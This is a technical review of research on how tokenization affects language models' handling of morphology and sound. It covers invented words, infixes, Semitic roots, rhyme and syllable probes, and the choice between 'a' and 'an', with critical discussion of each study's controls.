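| Tokenizer | Tokens per word | Bits per byte | All names | Names with an unseen word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 1.40 | 0.497 | 73.6 | 50.8 |
| BPE, with as many steps as Papaya | 1.40 | 0.486 | 75.5 | 52.9 |
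| Papaya, then BPE | 1.63 | 0.481 | 76.4 | 59.2 |
| BPE, with vowel signs split off | 4.40 | 0.512 | 76.5 | 60.0 |

With equal training steps, Papaya's advantage across all names was too small to be statistically significant. On names with an unseen word, it was 6.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 11.4). Papaya made no difference to labeling parts of speech or identifying the topic of a news article. These results fit the prediction that alignment helps most with unfamiliar words and that an average score can hide the benefit.

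The tokenizer in the last row of the table complicates this explanation, because it did just as well on unseen words by separating Nepali vowel signs from their consonants, regardless of morphemes. The improvement may simply have come from smaller tokens that recur in many words. Papaya, however, gets the same result with far fewer tokens and better predictions. The evidence is also limited, since each run had only 117 names with an unseen word, and the models may have been trained on some of those words before fine-tuning.

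### Negative prefixes on invented words

*Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) studied English affixes that express negation, such as un-, dis- and -less. Tokenizers often fail to isolate these affixes. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "anticlinal" into antic + l + inal. The researchers gave three models two worked examples, then asked whether a word contained negation. They repeated the test with a hyphen next to the affix, as in "un-intended", which usually forces the tokenizer to separate it. Finally, they attached affixes to invented words, as in "dis-roagly". The table covers only the words with negative affixes.

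| Model | Affix is a separate token | Correct, real words | Correct, with hyphen | Correct, invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 89.0% | 91.6% | 43.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 66% | 76.7% | 95.6% | 57.5% |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 75% | 85.5% | 94.8% | 62.7% |

The hyphen helped all three models, and it helped Llama 2 the most. But a hyphen also marks "un" as a prefix for any reader of English, so better tokens may not fully explain the improvement. Among ordinary words, Truong and colleagues found no significant correlation between whether the tokenizer isolated the affix and whether the model answered correctly.

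Accuracy was much lower on invented words, although the tokenizers isolated their affixes correctly. Flaws in the test may explain much of this gap, because most errors involved ambiguous affixes such as re-, para- and a-, which are negative in some words and not in others. "Retell" does not negate "tell", for example, and nobody could say whether an invented word with re- is negative without knowing the word's meaning. The models may have recognized negation in real words partly because they knew those words.

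### Putting endings in order

In agglutinative languages such as Turkish and Finnish, a word's endings have to come in a fixed order. In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) gave models a root and a shuffled list of affixes and asked for the complete word. They also replaced each root with an invented one and told the models what the new root meant.

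GPT-4 was the best of the models but scored 43 percentage points below native speakers on real Turkish roots and 51 points below on invented ones. The results in Finnish were similar. Invented roots lowered GPT-4's scores by about 10 points, but native speakers' scores by only 2 to 3. In Turkish, GPT-4's accuracy fell almost to zero on the words with the most affixes, whereas people did about as well on long words as on short ones. Models did better, in some cases by 20 points, when the affixes were already in the right order, so ordering them was a large part of the difficulty.

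To test whether tokenization was responsible, Ismayilzada and colleagues split the finished words with GPT-4's tokenizer and gave GPT-4 those pieces instead of the morphemes. Its accuracy on real Turkish roots hardly changed, which they suggest means tokenization may not be the underlying problem. But the experiment changed only the pieces in the prompt. GPT-4 had still learned Turkish from text that its tokenizer often split in awkward places. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

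### Rules or similar words?

A model that gives a correct answer on an invented word may have learned a rule, or it may have copied the pattern of a similar word. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) compared these explanations using English adjectives that become nouns with -ity or -ness. Adjectives ending in -able take -ity much more often than -ness ("availability"), and those ending in -ish take -ness ("selfishness"), but those ending in -ive and -ous vary.

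They gave GPT-J 50 invented adjectives with each of the four endings and recorded which noun it gave the higher probability. They then compared its choices with those of two much simpler programs trained on word pairs from the same text, one that learns rules and one that compares a new word with all the words it has stored. For -able and -ish, the two programs agreed, so the results for these endings don't show which explanation is better. For -ous, the comparison program matched GPT-J's choices 70% of the time and the best version of the rule program 66%. For -ive, the figures were 69% and 66%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

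For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule program chose "pepulativity", because its most reliable rule for adjectives ending in -tive adds -ity. GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness". So did the comparison program, which was influenced by words such as "manipulativeness", which occurs 1,544 times in GPT-J's training text, compared with 26 times for "manipulativity".

Hofmann and colleagues also found that GPT-J was more confident about nouns that were common in its training text, even for endings that almost always follow the same pattern. They argue that GPT-J therefore can't be using rules, since a rule should apply equally to common and rare words. That conclusion seems too strong, because a model that combined a general rule with memories of particular words might behave the same way.

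GPT-J and GPT-4 also differed from people. The researchers asked 22 English speakers to choose between the nouns. A version of the comparison program that counted each stored word once, however common it was, matched the majority choice for 76% of the -ive adjectives and 64% of the -ous ones. GPT-J matched it for 63% and 50%, and GPT-4 for 44% and 40%. People seem to be guided by how many different words follow a pattern, while these models give extra weight to the most frequent words.

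If models rely on similar words, tokenization could affect which words they treat as similar, though the study did not vary the tokenizer. A reader can see from the letters that "pepulative" resembles "manipulative", but a model has to detect the resemblance from shared tokens or from spelling information in its embeddings.

### When the model can see every letter

If hidden letters were the only obstacle, models that read words one symbol at a time should handle invented words as people do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) tests this with an irregular pattern in Spanish verbs. The verb *poner* ("to put") has the stem pon- in *pones* ("you put") and *pone* ("he or she puts"), but pong- in *pongo* ("I put"). The stem pong- also appears throughout the present subjunctive (*ponga*,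 *pongas*), a set of forms used for wishes and doubts, among other things. There is no obvious reason in sound or meaning for the "I" form to share a stem with the subjunctive, so a learner has to learn the grouping from the verbs themselves.

The researchers trained small transformers on verbs written in phonetic symbols, one per sound. Each model received two forms of a verb and had to produce a third. The researchers compared five designs that handled the labels for grammatical features, such as person and mood, differently. Two designs gave each label a position in the input sequence, like the sounds, while the other three treated the labels as unordered. About 10% of the training verbs were irregular, close to the natural share in Spanish. On real irregular verbs absent from the training data, the designs with unordered labels produced the right stem 68% to 75% of the time, compared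 with 40% and 57% for the other two. The designs with unordered labels also grouped the "I" form with the subjunctive, as Spanish does.

The invented verbs came from an earlier experiment with 107 Spanish speakers. Each verb's stem alternated between two forms, such as bus- and but-. The table shows how often people and models produced the stem that the Spanish pattern predicts.

| | "I" form | Subjunctive forms |
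|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers | 37% | 27–29% |
| Models with ordered labels | 47–50% | 47–50% |
| Models with unordered labels | 0–4% | 79–88% |

The models with unordered labels had captured the pattern best on real verbs. On invented verbs, they used the special stem throughout the subjunctive but almost never in the "I" form, where people were most likely to use it. The models with ordered labels treated all the forms alike. Overall, the models chose the predicted stem more often than people did, but none reproduced the human preference.

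Access to every sound was therefore not enough for these models to generalize as people do. How far this extends to language models is uncertain, because each model tested learned from only 232 verbs and no other Spanish. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues also point out that the invented verbs alternate consonants in ways that no Spanish verb does. These unfamiliar alternations may have caused the failures, even if the models had learned which forms share a stem.

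## What happens when a word's root is not a continuous string?

In "zarfs", the ending follows the root, so a tokenizer can cut between them. Other languages put grammatical material inside the root. In Tagalog, spoken in the Philippines, *sulat* means "write". Inserting the infix -um- after the first consonant gives *sumulat* ("wrote"), and inserting -in- gives *sinulat* ("was written"). Arabic and other Semitic languages, such as Hebrew and Amharic, build much of their vocabulary from roots made only of consonants, usually three. A pattern of vowels, sometimes with extra consonants, fits around them. The Arabic root k-t-b, which has to do with writing, gives *kataba* ("he wrote") and *kātib* ("writer"). Arnett and colleagues used this pair to explain why their alignment scores leave out Semitic languages.

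BPE joins only neighbouring symbols, so every token is an unbroken stretch of text. The letters of *sulat* are not all next to each other in *sumulat*, so no series of merges can produce the token "sulat" there, however large the vocabulary. An ordinary tokenizer could at best cut *sumulat* into s + um + ulat and *sinulat* into s + in + ulat. Both would then contain the token "ulat", but *sulat* would share it only if the tokenizer also cut that word into s + ulat, and BPE tends to keep common words whole. Written Arabic usually omits short vowels, so *kataba* appears as the letters k-t-b, but the long vowel in *kātib* has its own letter, which comes between the k and t of the root.

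Reading single characters does not fully solve the problem. *How Suitable Are Subword Segmentation Strategies for Translating Non-Concatenative Morphology?* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2021) tested translation models that read subwords and others that read characters. Both kinds had trouble with reduplication, which copies part of a word (Tagalog *takbo*, "run", becomes *tatakbo*), and with vowel harmony, which requires the vowels of a word to match.

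### Taking the infix out of Tagalog words

Antall and Saha built a Tagalog tokenizer that moves the infix out of the root before BPE begins. It looks for "um" or "in" after the first consonant or two, removes it, and checks whether the remainder occurs as a word in the Tagalog training text. If so, it writes the root first and then a marker for the infix. *Sumulat* becomes sulat + um@1 and *sinulat* becomes sulat + in@1, where @1 means that the infix belongs after the first letter. BPE then learns merges within these parts but cannot merge across the boundary between them.

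They compared this tokenizer with ordinary BPE trained on the same text. They adjusted the vocabulary sizes until both produced the same number of tokens per character, and repeated this at three different rates. Their tokenizer needed 16% to 33% more vocabulary entries to reach the same rate as BPE.

Beating BPE would not show that the roots have to be right, so they added a scrambled control, which takes apart the same words but removes the wrong letters. From *sumulat* it might remove the first u, leaving "smulat", or "umu", leaving "slat". It picks one wrong cut at random for each word and uses it throughout the corpus. *Sinulat* gets a random cut of its own, and only one of the 25 possible combinations leaves both words with the same remainder. (The scrambling is not perfect, since removing "mu" from *sumulat* also happens to leave "sulat".)

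Antall and Saha trained small models to translate English into Tagalog, with three training runs per tokenizer, each from a different random starting point. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures how much the letters and words overlap with those of a human translation, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the standard deviation between training runs for BPE or for correct roots, whichever is larger.

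| Tokens per character | BPE score | Gain with correct roots | Gain with scrambled roots | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.319 | 10.4 | +0.84 | not tested | 2.3 |
| 0.379 | 9.3 | +1.49 | +1.54 | 2.5 |
| 0.438 | 7.5 | +3.40 | +2.74 | 1.6 |

Correct roots beat BPE at every level, and the gain grew as the pieces got smaller. (The paper calls the last level the coarsest, but it has the most tokens per character, so its pieces are the smallest.) Only the gain of 3.40 is larger than the variation between runs, so the other two might disappear if the models were retrained. Scrambled roots did slightly better than correct ones at the middle level and 0.66 points worse at the last, but that 0.66 is only about a third of the variation between runs for that comparison. The experiment therefore found no benefit from identifying the right root, though it was too noisy to rule one out.

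Finding names in Tagalog sentences gave a different result. At the middle level, correct roots scored 2.3 F1 points higher than scrambled ones, about twice the variation between runs, so wrong cuts may do some harm in this task. However, correct roots did not significantly beat BPE at that level, and at the last level the gap between correct and scrambled roots was only 0.3 points.

The models had fewer than two million parameters and learned from 30,000 sentence pairs. Their translations were barely usable, with a chrF++ score around 10. The scrambled control also cuts the same words as the original tokenizer. Picking out the words that contain an infix takes some knowledge of Tagalog, and that selection may itself produce the gain. The infix rule applied to only 1.6% of words, which seems too few to raise the score by 3.4 points. The tokenizer also strips ordinary prefixes and suffixes,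 and if the control kept that step, much of the gain the two versions share may have nothing to do with infixes.

### Correct cuts and consistent cuts

Antall and Saha think consistency is the most likely explanation, but this does not fit the experiment well. They argue that both of their tokenizers always split a given word the same way, correctly or not, whereas BPE may split a rare form of a word differently from a common one. BPE also splits a given word the same way nearly every time, and the scrambled control is no more consistent than BPE across related words, because it splits *sumulat* and *sinulat* at random, independently of each other.

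It is also unclear why a linguistically correct cut would matter to a model, since token numbers are arbitrary. Suppose a tokenizer turned *sulat*, *sumulat* and *sinulat* into "slat" plus a marker, and used "slat" for no other words. Linguists would reject this cut, but the three words would still share one token number, just as they would with the right root. As long as the root is a single token, a correct cut can help only by giving related words something in common, and a wrong cut applied consistently to the whole family does this equally well.

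An experiment to test this would change only which words share a root token, keeping the number of tokens and which words are split the same. A further control would split randomly chosen words to test whether the choice of words matters.

Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, ran the first of these tests in Amharic. Roots are harder to see in written Amharic than in Arabic because each character stands for a consonant together with its vowel. *Säbbärä* ("he broke") and *säbari* ("breaker") both have the root s-b-r but share only their first character. Antall and Saha's tokenizer separates consonants from vowels and gives a word up to four tokens: a prefix, the root, the vowel pattern and a suffix. In the scrambled version, each word gets a random root token and keeps its other tokens. They trained small models to find names in news text, then repeated the experiment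 with new code and a different source of roots. The table gives differences in F1 points.

| Comparison | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled roots against BPE | +4.3 | −3.4 |
| Real roots against scrambled roots | +4.9 | +4.7 |
| Real roots against BPE | +9.1 | +1.3 |

Real roots scored almost five points higher than scrambled ones in both versions, so grouping related words seems to help. The effect of the finer cuts alone changed direction between the versions, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Comparing only real roots with BPE would have shown a large benefit in the first version and no clear benefit in the second.

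A few real roots cover many words, while random assignment spreads words evenly, and this difference could confound the comparison. The researchers therefore also shuffled the real roots among the words, which keeps the uneven distribution. Real roots still led by 2.9 points, or 5.2 when the shuffling stayed within groups of similarly frequent words, but in each comparison shuffled roots did better in one of the five training runs.

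The Amharic and Tagalog results conflict less than they seem to. The first Amharic tokenizer found a root in 71% of the words in the text, while the Tagalog infix rule applied to only 1.6%, so the Amharic tokenizer could affect far more words. In both languages, the evidence that correct roots matter comes from the task of finding names in text. Amharic translation showed no difference between real and scrambled roots, although the tokenizer could analyze only 60% of the distinct words in that test.

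The size of the Amharic benefit also depends on which internal states the model uses to label a word, a choice that papers often don't report. A word with several tokens has several such states. In the first version, real roots beat BPE by 9.1 points when the model averaged the states, but scored about two points lower than BPE when it used only the first. The choice made less than one point of difference in two larger models that others had trained on large amounts of text. Antall and Saha's own models had one to two million parameters and learned the task from 1,750 sentences, so it is unknown whether the benefit of real roots carries over to large models.

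### Splintering

A method called Splintering rearranges Hebrew words without needing a grammar or a list of roots. Gazit, Shmidman and colleagues (2025), in *Splintering Nonconcatenative Languages for Better Tokenization*, start from the fact that Hebrew has far fewer patterns than roots, so the letters of a pattern turn up in the same positions more regularly than those of a root. The method works as follows:

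1. Count how often each word occurs in Hebrew Wikipedia, leaving out words that occur fewer than ten times.
2. Take each word of four or more letters and try removing each letter in turn. If the remainder is a word, credit that removal (the letter and its position) with the remainder's frequency. Rank the removals separately for each word length, then go through the words again, counting only the highest-ranked removal that works for each.
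3. To encode a word, remove letters one at a time, preferring highly ranked removals and looking up to three steps ahead. Stop when three letters are left.
4. Replace each removed letter with a new symbol that records the letter and its position, so that a program can restore the original word.
5. Train an ordinary tokenizer on the rewritten text.

The Hebrew for "to work", *la'avod*, has five letters, roughly l-ʿ-b-o-d, where ʿ is a consonant. Counting from zero, Splintering first removes the o at position 3, leaving l-ʿ-b-d, and then the l at position 0, leaving the root ʿ-b-d. With a vocabulary of 2,000, ordinary BPE splits the word into lʿ + bod, dividing the root between two tokens. After Splintering, BPE produces one token for the root and one for the two removed letters.

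Gazit and colleagues trained a Hebrew BERT model on rewritten text, using the same corpus and settings as an existing model, DictaBERT. F1 on questions about a passage rose from 72.9 to 74.4, while the score for analyzing sentence structure stayed at 89.0. Accuracy in separating prefixes from words rose from 99.1% to 99.3%, which removes about a fifth of the errors. Hebrew can attach several short words, such as "and", "that" and "from", to the front of another word. Many of the resulting strings are rare, and DictaBERT often removed one letter too few from them.

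One question was about the first excavations at a site in Jerusalem. It used the word *xafirot* ("excavations"), while the relevant sentence used *xafirato* ("his excavation"), which differs in the middle as well as at the end. DictaBERT gave a date from a later sentence that contained *xafirot*, while the new model answered correctly. This fits the idea that Splintering makes related forms easier to connect, but the comparison reports only one score per model, with no measure of variation between runs. It also has no scrambled control, so the gain may come from something other than the roots.

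Splintering slightly increases the number of tokens per word, from 1.15 to 1.17 with a vocabulary of 128,000 and from 2.54 to 2.89 with a vocabulary of 800. It is also poorly suited to infixes, because it removes one letter at a time and each removal has to leave a real word. Removing -um- from *sumulat* would first produce "smulat" or "suulat", neither of which is a word.

It also does not work directly on Amharic, where removing a character removes a consonant along with its vowel. Reda and Pinter (2026) solve this in *FIDEL* by separating consonants and vowels first. They trained models of about 165 million parameters that differed only in how the text was prepared. With a vocabulary of 64,000, their main method raised the score for finding names from 61.1 to 63.6 and for classifying news from 91.0 to 92.3. It lowered the score for judging sentiment from 54.9 to 49.0. They suggest that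 names and news topics depend mostly on word stems, while sentiment depends more on affixes such as negation, which the method turns into obscure markers.

However, the roots may not explain the gains. With a vocabulary of 16,000, the best score for finding names (65.8, against 62.8 for ordinary tokens) came from a version that did not separate consonants from vowels and therefore cannot isolate the root in many words.

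### Large models with ordinary tokenizers

Some large models handle interrupted roots well without any such help. In *Morphemes Without Borders*, Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026) gave seven models an Arabic root and a pattern and asked for the resulting word. For example, k-t-b in the pattern of *mafʿūl* gives *maktūb* ("written"). They also combined each of 20 invented roots with five patterns. The table also gives the precision and recall of each tokenizer's cuts in formal Arabic text.

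| Model | Tokens per word | Precision | Recall | Correct, invented roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 18% | 17% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 23% | 85% | 92% |
| Fanar | 1.91 | 18% | 21% | 52% |
| Qwen3 | 2.11 | 24% | 33% | 30% |
| Cohere | 1.92 | 19% | 22% | 29% |
| Allam | 1.24 | 18% | 6% | 20% |
| Llama 3 | 2.15 | 19% | 27% | 10% |

GPT-4's tokenizer splits Arabic almost into single letters, which may make the consonants of a root easier to find, but GPT-4o did slightly better with less than half as many tokens. Alakeel and colleagues conclude that good alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for forming Arabic words. The two GPT models' scores support the claim that it isn't necessary, but the claim that it isn't sufficient has little support because none of the seven tokenizers aligned well, not even Fanar's, which its developers designed around morphemes. The alignment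 scores also reflect only prefixes and suffixes, since a root and its pattern have no boundary between them. Because the prompt supplied both the root and the pattern, the test shows that a model can assemble a word but not that it can recognize the root of a word it reads.

*PACUTE* (Montalan, Africa and colleagues, 2026) tested both skills in Filipino, the standardized form of Tagalog. Given a root and an affix, Gemini 3.5 Flash produced the right word 90.0% of the time, close to native speakers' 91.1%. GPT-5.5 edited letters perfectly but gave exactly the right answer only 64.7% of the time on a series of tasks that build up to taking words apart and recombining them. A typical model error was *sulumat* for *sumulat*, which has the right infix in the wrong place.

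Open-weight models did no better than chance on a multiple-choice version of the graded tasks. But one of them, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 83 on multiple-choice questions about forming words, where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100. It must therefore have learned a good deal about Filipino affixes, so its failure on the graded tasks may have other causes.

Montalan and colleagues also gave Gemma 2, a model with two billion parameters, further training on Filipino text. One version used the model's normal tokens, one used randomly split tokens, and one used tokens adjusted to Filipino affixes. All three stayed at chance on the graded tasks. This is weak evidence against affix-based tokens, because the model had already learned language with its original tokens. The extra training also lowered scores on the main part of the benchmark in all three versions, including the one with normal tokens.

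## Can a model learn the sounds of words from text tokens?

A model trained on text gets no audio, but some of what people write depends on sound. English speakers write "an hour" and "a university" because "hour" starts with a vowel sound and "university" with a consonant sound. Poets rhyme the ends of lines, and people often misspell words the way they say them. Dictionaries and encyclopedias also give pronunciations in phonetic symbols. Spelling helps too, although in English it is an inconsistent guide. "Cough" and "tough" end in the same four letters but don't rhyme, while "night" and "kite" rhyme despite their different spellings.

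Tokenization hides part of a word's spelling, but embeddings record many of a token's letters, so models still have some evidence of how words sound. According to *P-CoT* (2025), text-only models have latent knowledge of sound patterns but often struggle with explicit tasks, such as finding rhymes and counting syllables.

### Probing for rhymes, sounds and syllables

Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, looked for sound in the models' internal states instead of their answers. They trained simple linear probes on the state at the last token of a word or pair of words, for three tasks:

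- Rhyme: do two words share their stressed vowel and every sound after it? The test had 200 rhyming pairs and 200 others. Liao and Shi left out rhymes with the same last three letters, such as "procrastination" and "verification".
- Pronunciation: which sounds make up a word? The answers used a notation that writes "cat" as K AE T.
- Syllables: how many does a word have?

The rhyme probe was right 79.8% of the time in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The other two tasks are scored by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Llama 3.1 reached 0.39 for pronunciation and 0.71 for syllables. GPT-2, a much smaller model, reached 66.2% for rhymes, 0.19 for pronunciation and 0.63 for syllables. Probes trained on random numbers got about 50% on rhymes and an R² of about zero on the other tasks. The information was usually easiest to extract from layers between a fifth and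 three fifths of the way through a model, so a model may encode more than its final answers show.

The pronunciation scores are hard to interpret. Each of the 39 sounds had a number, and the probe had to predict the number for each position in the word. The numbering is arbitrary, but linear regression treats the numbers as quantities. If the evidence were split evenly between sound 5 and sound 25, the probe would predict 15, which is an unrelated sound. Liao and Shi acknowledge that the method is an awkward fit, but they chose it because a more powerful probe might learn the pronunciations itself.

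### Putting slashes between the letters

Liao and Shi tested whether tokens hide rhymes by writing the words with slashes between the letters. "Boy" became "b/o/y", which forces the tokenizer to give each letter its own token. The table shows the rhyme probe's accuracy at the input layer, before the model has done any processing, and at the best layer.

| Model | Normal text, input layer | Normal text, best layer | Slashes, input layer | Slashes, best layer |
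|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.0 | 71.0 | 68.6 | 79.5 |
| GPT-2 | 63.4 | 66.2 | 71.7 | 79.1 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 68.2 | 72.4 | 73.2 | 83.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5 | 80.8 | 55.8 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.4 | 80.7 | 56.3 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 | 79.8 | 56.3 | 85.1 |

Slashes raised the best score of every model, by 8 to 13 points for the three older models and by 2 to 5 for the others. Commas and dots worked about as well as slashes. ByT5, which reads bytes and needs no slashes, reached about 80%.

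However, the input-layer scores suggest a problem with the test. At that layer, the state at the last token reflects only that token and, in some models, its position in the text. A probe therefore cannot compare the two words and should do no better than chance, but for Llama 3.1 it was right 72.5% of the time on normal text. The second words in the rhyming pairs must differ from those in the other pairs in some way unrelated to the first word, perhaps by being shorter or more common.

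Length probably also explains some of the gain from slashes. With one token per letter, the position of the last token shows how many letters the pair has. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which add position at the input layer, scored 69% to 73% there with slashes, while Mistral and the Llama models, which don't, scored about 56%. So for the older models, much of the improvement may come from making length easier to detect. A fairer test would use each word equally often in rhyming and non-rhyming pairs and match the pairs for length. For example, "kite" would appear once after "night" and once after a five-letter word that doesn't rhyme with it.

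Slashes did not reliably help when Liao and Shi asked the models directly whether two words rhymed. Even if finer tokens make rhymes easier to find in the models' internal states, the models don't necessarily use this information in their answers.

Further training was more successful. Liao and Shi trained Llama 3.1 on 3,000 ordinary conversations, in which it sometimes had to give a word's pronunciation in phonetic symbols, and 1,200 examples of the three sound tasks. The answers in these examples begin with the pronunciation and then reason from it. For instance, "cat" is /kæt/ and "hat" is /hæt/, and both end in /æt/, so they rhyme. The model improved on all three tasks, but its scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by about one point each. The tokenizer stayed the same, so the way it splits words had not made these tasks impossible. Writing out the sounds seems to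 help in much the same way as spelling out "strawberry" before counting its r's.

### When tokens match syllables

Liao and Shi also asked whether models represent a word's sound better when its tokens match its syllables. They measure the mismatch with the syllabification-tokenization alignment distance (STAD). A word with n + 1 letters has n gaps where a boundary could fall. Let bᵢ be 1 if the tokenizer cuts at gap i and 0 if it doesn't, and let cᵢ be the same for syllables. The distance is the share of gaps where the two disagree:

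STAD = (|b₁ − c₁| + … + |bₙ − cₙ|) / n

"Musical" has seven letters and six gaps. Its syllables are mu-si-cal, but the Llama 3 tokenizer splits it into mus + ical.

| Gap | m–u | u–s | s–i | i–c | c–a | a–l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllable boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token boundary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The token and syllable divisions disagree at three of the six gaps, so the distance is 0.5. If the tokenizer kept the word whole, they would disagree only at the two syllable boundaries, and the distance would be 0.33. Leaving a word whole therefore gives a better score than cutting it in the wrong place.

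For each model, the table compares 1,000 aligned words (distance of zero) with 1,000 misaligned words (distance above 0.25). It gives R² at the best layer for each group.

| Model | Syllables, aligned | Syllables, misaligned | Pronunciation, aligned | Pronunciation, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.999 | 0.626 | 0.056 | 0.085 |
| GPT-2 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.232 | 0.148 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.967 | 0.787 | 0.219 | 0.169 |
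| Mistral 7B | 0.913 | 0.806 | 0.314 | 0.317 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.370 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.939 | 0.789 | 0.387 | 0.349 |

Liao and Shi conclude that tokens that match syllables help a model capture the rhythm of words, but token counting is a simpler explanation for the large differences in syllable counting. When the distance is zero, token and syllable boundaries coincide, so the word has as many tokens as syllables. A probe could get every such aligned word right by counting tokens, even if the model had encoded nothing about sound. Counting tokens would often give the wrong answer for misaligned words.

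BERT's near-perfect score fits this explanation because it comes from the input layer. That layer provides only the last token and its position, which gives the number of tokens before it. GPT-Neo's input layer reached 0.945 in the same way. GPT-2's input layer also encodes position but reached only 0.027, and it is unclear why. For pronunciation, the differences are much smaller and are sometimes reversed. Counting tokens may contribute there too, since the number of tokens helps predict how many sounds an aligned word has.

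A good control for token count would split the same word in two ways, each with as many tokens as the word has syllables, such as mu + si + cal and mus + ic + al. Both splits have three tokens, so any advantage for the first would have to come from where the boundaries fall. Comparing only words with the same number of tokens would not work as well, because all aligned words with two tokens have two syllables, which leaves no variation for the probe to predict.

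This control would also remove differences between the two groups of words. Liao and Shi found that misaligned words have more relatives in other languages, as "musical" does in Czech *muzikál* and Finnish *musikaali*. They suspect that borrowing leads to unusual letter sequences, which tokenizers split in odd places. If so, borrowed words may be harder for a model to pronounce for reasons other than tokenization, such as irregular spelling.

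### One direction for "a" and "an"

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* provides the main evidence that models can learn sound-based patterns despite tokenization. In it, Kim and Lee studied how models choose between "a" and "an".

One experiment used three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 3 1B. The data were tokens from English Wikipedia that begin a word and follow the same form of the indefinite article at least 95% of the time. A linear classifier was trained to tell from a token's embedding whether it takes "a" or "an". The training tokens, about 9,000 for each model, all had a first letter that predicts the right article, as in "banana" and "apple". The test tokens were all exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", so a classifier that relied on the first letter would get all of them wrong.

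| Model | Exceptions classified correctly | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 of 41 | none |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 39 of 41 | heir, honors |
| Gemma 3 1B | 49 of 50 | hei |

A linear classifier finds a direction in the space of embeddings, and here tokens that take "an" lie farther along it than tokens that take "a". After Kim and Lee removed this direction from all the embeddings, a new classifier trained on what was left did no better than chance. A small neural network, which could have found a more complicated pattern, also came close to chance. Each model therefore seems to store the distinction along a single direction.

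To find out whether the models use it, Kim and Lee invented 500 tokens that had no spelling at all. They drew each embedding z at random from a distribution matching those of real words, took out its component along the direction d, and added back a chosen amount α:

z(α) = z − (z · d)d + αd

Versions of the same invented token then differed only in α. The models had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …", with the new token as the noun. Chinese doesn't distinguish "a" from "an", so the source sentence didn't indicate which to use. When α equaled the average for words that take "a", all three models strongly preferred "a". When it equaled the average for words that take "an", they preferred "an", though less strongly, perhaps because "a" is much more common in English.

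The models had never seen these tokens, so they must have learned something that applies across words and doesn't depend on having the letters of a particular word.

### Choosing an article before the noun exists

When a model writes "an hour", it has to choose "an" before it has written "hour". Kim and Lee tested whether it plans the noun in advance. They trained a linear map to take the model's internal state when it predicts the article and estimate its state one step later, when it predicts the next word. In the late layers, the top five predictions from the estimated state included the actual next word in about 90% of cases. The predictions were much less accurate when a random word replaced the article.

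The 90% figure comes only from passages in which the model's first choice was correct for both the article and the next word. It therefore applies to predictable words, and a model may plan less when several nouns would fit.

Kim and Lee then used the map in reverse to find the a/an direction inside the earlier state. They moved the state along that direction to the average for the other article and let the model continue. At the most effective layer, this changed the model's article in roughly 84% to 90% of cases. The mechanism also appeared in the much larger Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. There, the forecast was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 45.1% for random words, and the intervention changed 86.1% of the articles.

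Many languages have the same kind of choice. Kim and Lee repeated the test with invented tokens in four of them, using a different model for each.

| Language | Forms | What the choice depends on | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | -eul or -reul, marking the object | whether the noun ends in a consonant | *chaek-eul* (book), *sagwa-reul* (apple) |
| Turkish | -de/-te or -da/-ta, "at" | the noun's last vowel | *evde* (at home), *okulda* (at school) |
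| Italian | un or uno, "a" | the sounds at the start of the noun | *un libro* (a book), *uno studente* (a student) |
| French | le/la or l', "the" | whether the noun starts with a vowel sound | *la maison* (the house), *l'école* (the school) |

The Turkish choice follows vowel harmony, so the ending has e after vowels made at the front of the mouth, such as e and i, and a after vowels made at the back, such as a and o. In all four languages, moving an invented token along the learned direction shifted the model toward the corresponding form.

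In French and Italian, the article comes before the noun, so the model again has to plan ahead. The forecast contained the right noun 94.8% of the time in French and 91.4% in Italian, compared with 57.0% and 36.9% for random words. The intervention changed 74.9% of the French articles and 66.3% of the Italian ones.

Finally, Kim and Lee used the invented English tokens in yes-or-no questions about whether the noun begins with a consonant or vowel sound. Moving a token along the direction affected these answers much less strongly and consistently than it affected the choice of article. The model apparently couldn't use the information that determined the article to answer a direct question about sound.

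### Sound, or the company a word keeps?

Kim and Lee call the direction phonological, but they labeled each word by whether "a" or "an" comes before it in Wikipedia, not by its pronunciation. A model could learn a category of words that take "an" without connecting it to sound, much as it can learn which French nouns take *le* and which take *la*. That choice depends on gender, which is mostly not a matter of sound.

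The direction could record either a word's first sound or the article before it, because the two agree for every word in the test. The exceptions show that it doesn't simply record the first letter, because "hour" falls on the same side as "apple". But both words also follow "an" in the training text. The invented tokens don't distinguish sound from article either. Moving a token toward the words that take "an" makes the model write "an", which would also happen if the direction recorded only the article.

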